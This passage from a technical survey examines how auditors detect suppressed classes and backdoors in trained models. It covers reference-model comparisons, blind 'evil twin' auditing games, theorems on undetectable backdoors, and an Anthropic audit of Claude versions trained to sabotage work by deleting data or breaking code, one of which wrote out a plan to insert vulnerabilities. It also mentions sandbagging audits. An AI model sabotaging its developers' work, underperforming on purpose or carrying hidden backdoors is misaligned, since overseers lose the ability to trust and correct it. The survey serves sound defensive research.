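Finding the class in the hidden features does not show that anyone meant to hide it. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network on the nine remaining classes, with correct labels. Recall on the tenth fell from 94% to zero, while accuracy on the others stayed at 93.2%. The features could not have changed, because only the last layer was trainable. A developer adapting a model this way could accidentally produce the same result by leaving one class out of the new data.

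Failure to recover a class in the tests does not rule out deliberate suppression either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe recovered less of the class from a network where NegGrad+ had deliberately removed it than from a network trained without it.

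## Comparing models and running blind audits

Tests of hidden features mean little without a control, and comparison strengthens other kinds of evidence too. An inspector with a reference model can directly measure how a suspect model's outputs, weights and features differ from the reference. But two untampered models also differ, so the inspector has to know how large ordinary differences are.

### What a reference model adds

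The best reference is an earlier version of the suspect model. If someone has edited only the bias for "cat", subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives zero everywhere except at that bias. Checks of row length and row average miss a weight moved from one feature to another, but subtraction shows it as two changed numbers in one row. Subtraction can't isolate a single edit after further training, which changes nearly every weight.

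An auditor can compare the two models' outputs without labeled data. Suppose both models classify the same 10,000 photographs, and the reference model classifies 1,000 of them as "cat". If the suspect model classifies only 30 of those 1,000 as "cat", the class is probably suppressed. Detecting triggered suppression this way requires photographs that contain the trigger.

Features are harder to compare between networks than biases are. Two networks trained from different starting weights may both respond to whiskers, one in feature 7 and the other in feature 212. Comparing their features number by number then makes no sense, and neither does comparing their last-layer rows, which multiply those features.

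### How much untampered models differ

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 medical image classifiers, 50 for each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. All but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet some of the 50 models disagreed with others on 1.2% of the images in one blood-cell group and on 50% in one breast-ultrasound group.

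Two such models should disagree about as often as each one is wrong, provided their predicted probabilities match how often they are right. Models with 95% accuracy should therefore disagree on about 5% of images. If the rule holds roughly within each class, the 97% disagreement on "cat" in the example above is far outside the normal range, whereas 40% disagreement would be normal for a class with 60% recall.

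Overall accuracy also varies with the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports that changing the seed can by itself explain an accuracy gap of half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), models that differ only in seed perform much more similarly on the whole population of images than on a particular test set. A larger test set should therefore shrink the gap in accuracy, but not the disagreement on individual images.

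The effect of removing a class can vary far more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 networks from different seeds for each task and applied several unlearning methods to all of them. Recall on the removed class had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points with one method that weakens the weights most important to that class, and practically zero with a method that uses random labels. An inspector who tries to reproduce a suspected method of suppression on a single clean model could therefore get an unrepresentative result.

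A raw difference in weights between language models can be misleading. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked every token, or piece of text, in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuning changes acted on it. The rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tuned versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the ranking measured had nothing to do with a backdoor.

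Khilar's solution was to compare each value with its range in several clean models:

standard score = (suspect's value − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

The same calculation works for recall. If five clean models have recalls of 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92% on a class, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 1.6 points. A suspect model with 60% recall scores −19, while one with 87% scores −1.9, which is common enough to expect in at least one class out of a hundred.

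The clean reference models should also be trained the same way as the suspect. When Khilar tested six clean models trained with a different recipe from the references, two set off false alarms. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the same typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoor.

Comparing a model only with its clean predecessor can produce false detections. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned language models to contain backdoors, then trained controls on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results looked like detections when they compared the backdoored models only with the original model, but the controls showed that they were not. One method ranked the trigger near the top, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had learned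 to process the phrase without learning any hidden behaviour. For class suppression, the corresponding control would be a model trained on the same images with correct labels.

### Which class changed most

In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each sends weight updates to a central server, which combines them. If the participants later remove a class, the server has the model from before and after the removal. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) showed that the server can use the two versions to work out which class was removed.

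For each class i, they add up the absolute changes in its last-layer weights to get V_i and take the absolute change in its bias, B_i. The class's score is

S_i = ½ V_i / (V_1 + … + V_K) + ½ B_i / (B_1 + … + B_K)

The method treats the class with the highest score as the removed one. Suppose three classes have total weight changes of 2, 1 and 1, and bias changes of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first class accounts for 50% of the weight change and 60% of the bias change, so it scores 0.55. The other two score 0.225 each.

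Zhou and Zhu tested the score on CIFAR-10 with ten participants. They removed classes by retraining without them or by pruning the parts of the network most specific to them. The score identified every removed class in all trials with one, two or three classes removed. With four removed, it identified all four in 80% of trials and three in the rest.

This is direct evidence about always-on suppression, but the task was easier than an inspector's because the server's search started from the fact that a removal had taken place and the number of classes to look for. Some class always has the highest score, even when nothing is wrong, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. To measure those, an inspector would need scores from harmless updates of similar size.

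The score also ignores whether a weight or bias rose or fell. In Mai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the weight rows of the classes in the new data grew much longer, so the largest change could belong to a class that was present rather than absent. Zhou and Zhu did not try recording the direction of each bias change, which might help because plain gradient descent lowers the bias of an absent class.

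### Ordering a model as a mystery shopper

An inspector without an earlier version of the model can train reference models from scratch if the data and training recipe are available. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer, orders a model from a commercial training service, supplies the data, and checks whether the service has added a backdoor.

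The backdoors in their study respond to natural content instead of an added pattern, so trigger inversion has no patch to reconstruct. In one example, the service adds pictures of fruit and vegetables to the training data and labels them "horse". The trained model recognises horses as usual but also classifies fruit as horses.

The authority trains 14 clean models with different random seeds and 14 with backdoors of its own, since it can't know which content the service chose. To compare two models, it runs both on the same images. For each image, it calculates the distance between their lists of logits, z and z′:

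d = 1 − (z · z′) / (|z| |z′|)

The distance between the models is the standard deviation of d over all the images. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority picks the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models.

Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models found plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. With 14 models of each kind, a J of 0.86 means 26 of the 28 verdicts were right. Berta and colleagues tried five sets of comparison images, including test images, training images and images reconstructed from the suspect model.

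| Data, ordinary training | J with test images | J with the best image set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagewoof, dog breeds | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| VGGFace2, 100 people | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Results improved when the authority ordered adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed images to make it harder to fool. With test images, J then reached 1 on CIFAR-10 at both strengths the researchers tried. On Imagenette, it reached 1 at one strength and 0.86 at the other. K-Arm, a trigger-inversion detector, never exceeded 0.36 on these two datasets. But 28 correct verdicts out of 28 are compatible with a true J of 0.80, and the researchers chose their distance measure based partly on the same groups of models.

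In a harder test, some of the backdoored models came from a simulated service that knew the method and tried to evade it. J fell to 0.48 with test images and 0.72 with reconstructed ones. The approach takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse the threshold as long as the task stays secret. The approach cannot check a service that trains on private data. A service that trained for fewer rounds than agreed, or ignored instructions, could also fail the check without adding a backdoor.

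These backdoors make a class too broad, while suppression makes it too narrow. The distance d increases in both cases, so a model whose "cat" logit is always low should also stand out. The standard deviation of d helps detect such a model. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and d is 0.1 on every image except those of one suppressed class, where it is 0.8. The suppressed class raises the average distance by only 0.0007, but it raises the standard deviation from zero to 0.022. Ordinary variation between images could still hide that increase, so an inspector should also calculate the distance separately for each class.

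Berta and colleagues often detected backdoored models using clean test images, because training on the extra content had also changed the models' logits on ordinary images. This is their most useful finding for suppression triggered by natural content, such as rain, which might similarly change logits on images without rain. However, they did not test any form of suppression.

### Choosing between twins

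In a blind audit, one team alters a model and another tries to find out what is wrong with it without being told. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds of such a game in *Who's the Evil Twin?*. In each round, a "red team" prepared pairs of similar models, one with an undesired behaviour and one without. A "blue team" had to tell them apart and could ask for hints.

The first round used CIFAR-10 classifiers. In 20% of one twin's training images, the red team drew a small red triangle in the top-left corner and changed the label to "truck". The trigger worked 90.4% of the time. On clean images, the twins' accuracy differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points. Changing the seed alone can cause a difference of half a point, so the auditors could not use accuracy to tell which twin had been trained on the altered images.

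The blue team tried five methods:

- **Adversarial examples.** The team changed every pixel slightly in the direction that made a chosen wrong label more likely. It accused the twin that was easier to push towards the chosen labels.
- **Integrated gradients.** This technique estimates how much each pixel contributes to an output by adding up gradients along a path from a blank or random image to the real one. The contributions should add up to the total change in the output, and the team accused the twin with the larger average error.
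- **Feature comparison.** A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, separated features the twins shared from features only one of them had. The team looked at how the unshared features affected the logits, especially the one for "truck".
- **Noise.** The team added more and more random noise to the images. It accused the twin whose performance on each class fell least like that of a clean model the team had trained itself.
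- **Learned perturbations.** The team searched for changes to the first layer's output that altered the final output most. It accused the twin whose perturbations were less similar to those of its own clean model.

A coin toss would be right half the time, so small samples need care. The chance of getting at least 11 of 15 pairs right by guessing is

(1365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 5.9%

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 right.

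| Method | Pairs | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 50 | 82% | 3 in a million |
| Adversarial examples, "truck" only | 50 | 100% | Practically zero |
| Integrated gradients | 15 | 11 of 15 | 6% |
| Feature comparison | 15 | 9 of 15 | 30% |
| Noise | 50 | 58% | 16% |
| Learned perturbations | 50 | 43% | More than 80% |

Only adversarial examples clearly beat guessing. The perfect score required a hint that trucks made up 28% of the labels in the poisoned training data instead of 10%, which revealed the target class. The same hint did not help the noise method, which scored 54% on trucks alone.

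The result for integrated gradients is suggestive at best. If five useless methods each had a 6% chance of reaching such a score, at least one would do so about 26% of the time. A second test based on the same pixel contributions got only 8 of 15 pairs right. Balappanawar and colleagues also say they found that the error measure correlated with the poisoned twin, so they may have chosen it after seeing some answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an audit of language models that deliberately underperform, warns that success after the answers are known is weak evidence of success in a blind test. That audit could not estimate a detection rate either, because it had only ten models and one blue team.

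The adversarial perturbations that pushed images towards "truck" showed no sign of the trigger, a red triangle. The blue team knew which twin to reject, but not what would activate it.

In the second round, neither twin had a backdoor. The red team had given one adversarial training and the other ordinary training, and defined the ordinary one as undesired. Adversarial examples again identified the undesired model every time, which suggests that the method detects something broader than backdoors. An inspector who finds that a suspect model is easier to fool than its reference should therefore first check whether their training differed in some harmless way.

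The first-round backdoor also forced a target class, so the blue team could look for a label that was too easy to reach. For triggered suppression, the corresponding test would be the reversed search, run on both twins and compared class by class, but nobody in these games tried it. The blue team also knew that exactly one twin was compromised. An inspector with a single suspect model has to decide whether it is compromised at all, and the scores do not measure how often the method would flag a clean model. Always-on suppression would have been much easier to detect, since a table of recall by class would have separated the twins.

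### Finding a subject that a model has lost

The sixth round came closer to suppression because the red team removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from the language model LLaMA-2-7B. General tests were inconclusive, and prompting each model to check the other's list of the best books revealed nothing. A crosscoder found two related neurons, which the team considered weak evidence.

The blue team succeeded by measuring perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p_1, …, p_n, the perplexity is

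exp(−(log p_1 + … + log p_n) / n)

A two-token title with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4. If both probabilities fall to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 100.

The team had a strong hint that one model lacked knowledge of certain literature. They put 1,000 popular book titles into a sentence about the speaker's favourite book and ranked them by perplexity. J. K. Rowling wrote seven of the highest-ranked titles, more than anyone else. The team then talked to the models and confirmed which one had lost knowledge of the Harry Potter series.

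The hint mattered because it told the team what kind of list to make. A language model could have lost any subject, and the model contains no list of them. An image classifier has a fixed set of outputs, so the inspector already has the complete list of classes that could be missing. The equivalent test compares, for each class, the probability that the suspect and reference models give the correct label. It still requires examples of each class, which are harder to obtain than book titles.

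### An audit of deliberate saboteurs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tested its own auditing process in January 2026. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to hide the sabotage. Two harmless versions served as controls. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

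The researcher identified all five correctly, which had about a 3% chance of happening by tossing a coin for each. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The auditor had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but those conversations had little effect on averages taken over thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest misconduct scores.

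The researcher also missed some evidence during the game. One saboteur, given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities. One harmless model raised some suspicion by giving a false report when asked to monitor another system.

Much of this does not carry over to image classifiers. Some of the saboteurs wrote down their intentions, and deleting a file can be incriminating on its own. A classifier only outputs labels or scores, and a single truck labelled "car" looks like an ordinary error. Treutlein and colleagues expect similar difficulty with language models that only do slightly worse work, where auditors might have to measure average performance instead of reading individual conversations. Their automated auditors did not do this effectively.

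Their finding about averages does apply, because overall accuracy can hide a suppressed class. An inspector should therefore look at the classes and images on which the suspect and reference models differ most. This only helps if some of the test images trigger the suppression, whereas the automated auditor could write new situations until one provoked sabotage.

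## What can be proved about detection

What an inspector can prove also depends on whether the test inputs ever set off the suppression. With enough labelled examples, an inspector can rule out always-on suppression of a given size at any chosen confidence level. Ordinary tests offer no such guarantee for triggered suppression, and researchers have proved that reading the weights does not help either for some kinds of model.

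### A bound for always-on suppression

Suppose a class's normal recall is R and an inspector wants to detect a fall of at least δ. The inspector tests n independent examples of the class and flags it if the measured recall is below the midpoint, R − δ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that measured recall is too high by t or more to exp(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to its being too low. A wrong verdict requires an error of at least δ/2, so the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm are each at most

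exp(−nδ²/2)

To keep both below α, the inspector needs

n ≥ (2/δ²) ln(1/α)

For a fall of 50 points and an error probability α of 1%, this gives 8 × 4.61, or 37 examples. To check 1,000 classes with at most a 1% chance of any false alarm, the inspector divides α by 1,000, which raises the number only to 93 per class. Smaller falls take many more examples to detect. A fall of 5 points in a single class takes 3,685.

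An inspector who does not know R can run a reference model on the same examples and compare the two recalls. The difference in score on each example can be −1, 0 or 1. This range is twice that of a single model's score, so the bound requires four times as many examples, or 148 for a 50-point fall. The bound is conservative because it holds for every value of R, and an exact calculation for a particular R usually gives a smaller number.

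The guarantee holds however the suppression was introduced, whether by false labels, an absent class or edited weights, because the test uses only the model's predictions. It requires test images from the same population as those the model will classify in use.

### Why ordinary tests cannot bound triggered suppression

Suppose a clean model and a tampered one differ only on inputs with the trigger, and a random test input has the trigger with probability p. The probability that n tests include at least one such input is at most np. If they include none, the two models give identical results, so whatever rule the inspector applies to the results, the probability of an alarm differs between the models by at most np. With p = 10⁻³⁰, a billion tests give a difference of at most 10⁻²¹. If the trigger never occurs in the test population, p is zero and no number of tests can distinguish the models.

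Testing on random images can put an upper bound on a model's average error rate. If a model correctly labels 3,000 random images of the victim class, the inspector can be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than one in a thousand images of that class. But the model could still fail on every triggered image, as long as those make up less than a thousandth of the class. The definition of triggered suppression uses only recall on triggered inputs, which the tests do not include.

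An inspector cannot try every possible input. Even at 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images. However, the inspector can choose inputs deliberately or study the weights, and the argument about random tests does not rule out detecting suppression in these ways.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show that such methods can also fail. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company could secretly keep a way to get any application approved by changing a few of the application's details.

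Their definition compares two training procedures. One is the ordinary procedure. The other returns a classifier together with a secret key, which lets its holder change an input slightly and so change its label. Let h be a classifier from the ordinary procedure and h̃ one from the other. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr(A raises an alarm on h̃) − Pr(A raises an alarm on h)|

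is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which is comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. An efficient test that flags 5% of clean models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues obtained one result for tests with black-box access and two for tests with white-box access, which includes every weight:

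| Training procedure | Access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | White-box | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU network | White-box | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points. The planted clique problem is to spot a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. Both white-box procedures use networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the output stage. These networks are far simpler than the deep networks in the earlier experiments. The lattice theorem also assumes that no input lies too close to the boundary between the classes, and the proof for ReLU networks is only a sketch.

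The black-box theorem applies to any classifier, but an inspector who has the weights may be able to see that the model contains a backdoor. Even with the weights, though, no efficient search can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The reversed search for a pattern that drives images out of a class would therefore miss the implanted trigger, although it could still find ordinary adversarial patterns.

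### Which of these theorems cover suppression

None of them covers always-on suppression. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, a backdoored model can pass for an accurate one only if triggered inputs are vanishingly rare in the data. Otherwise, one could tell the two models apart by counting their mistakes, as the recall test does.

The three results apply to triggered suppression to varying degrees. All three concern classifiers with two labels, where suppressing one class is the same as targeting the other. The black-box theorem covers triggered suppression as stated, because the key holder can choose the output. If the trigger always produces "benign", recall on malicious files falls to zero and recall on benign files does not fall. The planted clique result also applies, because its trigger only changes negative answers to positive ones and so suppresses the negative class.

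The lattice theorem needs an extra step to apply to class suppression, because its trigger reverses whatever label the model would have given. Both classes therefore lose recall, which violates the margin ε. An attacker who holds the key could use the trigger only on inputs of one class, but the suppression would then come partly from that choice of inputs.

Applying the black-box result to more than two classes requires a short inference. Suppose the trigger works only on images that the original model assigns to the victim class. The tampered model then differs from the original on fewer inputs than it would without this restriction, so finding one of those inputs should be no easier.

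### How secure the assumptions are

The theorems depend on unproven assumptions. Each assumption implies that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient algorithm, and nobody has proved this. An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would remove the basis of the lattice theorem, and one for planted clique would remove the basis of the theorem that assumes planted clique is hard. A faster algorithm that still took more than polynomial time, even one much faster than exponential, would only force an attacker to use larger keys or networks.

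Two papers from 2026 changed what the results depend on. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a form of undetectability that requires no hardness assumption. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m outputs.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
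- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

When n values are compressed into m, a test's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, even with unlimited computing power. Compressing 10,000 values into 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that an efficient test can achieve about this advantage. They still need a cryptographic assumption to show that nobody without the key can find an equally effective trigger.

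Their backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output. They note that such pairs can cause false negatives, but the theorem does not establish that the two inputs belong to different classes. The backdoor would amount to suppression only if adding the trigger turned an input of another class into a genuine victim-class input and the model kept the old label, which is a substantial extra requirement.

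Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that are more effective than the secret one. This does not expose the backdoor, because a clean model of the same kind must be just as easy to fool. Otherwise, the difference could be used to detect the backdoor efficiently.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box claim to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The proof assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem linked to planted clique, is computationally hard. It compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, rather than with ordinarily trained models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this comparison is fair because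 a sound detector should accept any model that behaves correctly. But an inspector who has the original weights, or knows what such models normally look like, has information that the theorem leaves out. The trigger also causes images of every class to be classified as one target class, so the theorem as stated covers suppression only when there are two classes.

Other work on edited weights makes narrower claims. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proves under mild assumptions that its edits evade named detectors, including Neural Cleanse. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin) reports experiments in which hand-edited weights evaded many existing defences. A different detector might still catch these edits, or the face-recognition edit that passes a rank test.

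### When the trigger enters through labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a conclusion that appears to conflict with these theorems. The conclusion concerns the trigger rule V, a function that equals 1 for inputs that should set off the backdoor and 0 for all others. Knowing one trigger may not help a defender if the rule allows endless new ones, so Kaneko asks whether the defender can reconstruct the rule.

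Kaneko calls a backdoor poisoning-based if V influences training only through labels. The attacker may choose the population of training inputs, but the backdoor has to work on that same population. The network design, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Poisoned training takes examples labelled according to V and produces a model that gives the attacker's chosen output when V is 1 and behaves normally when V is 0.
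2. Anyone can turn this model into a guess at V by checking whether it gives the attacker's output. If the backdoor fails on 10% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the guess has the same error rates.
3. Poisoned training is therefore itself a method of learning V from labelled examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn V equally well.
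5. If no efficient method can learn V, poisoning cannot install it either.

Adding a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the trigger rules applied to lists of 16 numbers. One checked whether the number at a secret position was large, and the other used a secret weighted sum of all 16. Three more came from earlier attacks on text. The table shows how accurately each side separated triggers from other inputs when training used 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

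| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Number at a secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Combination of words | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones, because they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

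The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. In another experiment, the backdoor required up to ten particular strings to appear together, and the defender used a trigger-inversion tool to find likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the backdoor used one or two strings, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko leaves open how to obtain triggers in general, and the result does not show that a defender can tell whether a model has a backdoor. The theorem also excludes attacks that tailor the training inputs to the trigger, as some attacks with correct labels do.

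The theorem assumes one fixed malicious output, so it directly covers triggered suppression when the suppressed images all go to the same class. If they go to different classes, the defender needs another way to tell that the backdoor has fired. For images known to belong to the victim class, the defender can treat any wrong label as that sign. The argument should then still work, with the model's ordinary mistakes counted as misfires. At 90% normal recall, these would affect 10% of untriggered images of that class. The argument doesn't apply to always-on suppression, which has no hidden rule to reconstruct.

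### Why both results can be true

The 2022 constructions fall outside Kaneko's definition because information about the trigger reaches the weights without passing through the labels. In the black-box theorem, the attacker modifies the model directly. In the white-box results, the attacker follows the training algorithm on the correct data but tampers with its random numbers.

The results also concern different tasks. The 2022 theorems are about detecting whether a model has a backdoor, while Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples. A backdoor can be impossible to detect even if its trigger is easy to reconstruct. In the lattice construction, the trigger is the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change learns the whole secret.

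An inspector who can verify the training process may be able to rule out constructions that require tampering with it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, with random numbers the trainer did not control. This would take substantial resources, and it is harder to arrange when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise. It would not rule out poisoned data, so the inspector would have to check the data separately.

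### Catching the trigger when it appears

A defender may not need to detect the backdoor in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the defender examines each input as it arrives. An attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f and a population of inputs, and one of those inputs is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker must produce a second function f* that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which pair it has received.

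The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who knew it before choosing f could make the clean and backdoored cases look identical by swapping the roles of the two functions.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by learning. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, uses the sample to predict the answer on the new input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. This works because a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs usually contains none on which f and f* differ, so the defender learns the normal behaviour.

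The defender's probability of error is at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the permitted functions can label in every possible combination. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, that is 1.5%. For a network with ten million weights, d could easily be ten million or more, and the same guarantee would require ε to be one in ten billion. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no defender can improve on this bound in the worst case, apart from the constant.

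The defender's method can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the permitted functions, an efficient defence exists. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a secure way to scramble programs) exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Neural networks can implement these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled construction.

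Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions, because a change that affects very few inputs needs a long chain of questions to single them out. An unusually long chain is therefore suspicious.

The game can be applied to suppression by having the function answer "yes" when the model predicts the victim class. Suppression then changes "yes" to "no", whichever other label the model gives. The defender's guarantees still hold because a suppression attacker has fewer options than the game allows. They are weaker for rare classes because they average over all inputs. If one input in a hundred belongs to the victim class, the error rate on triggers from that class could be a hundred times the average. The impossibility result needs an extra step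 because its attacker changes answers in both directions. The guarantees do not cover a sticker that never appears in ordinary inputs, because the game draws its trigger from those inputs.
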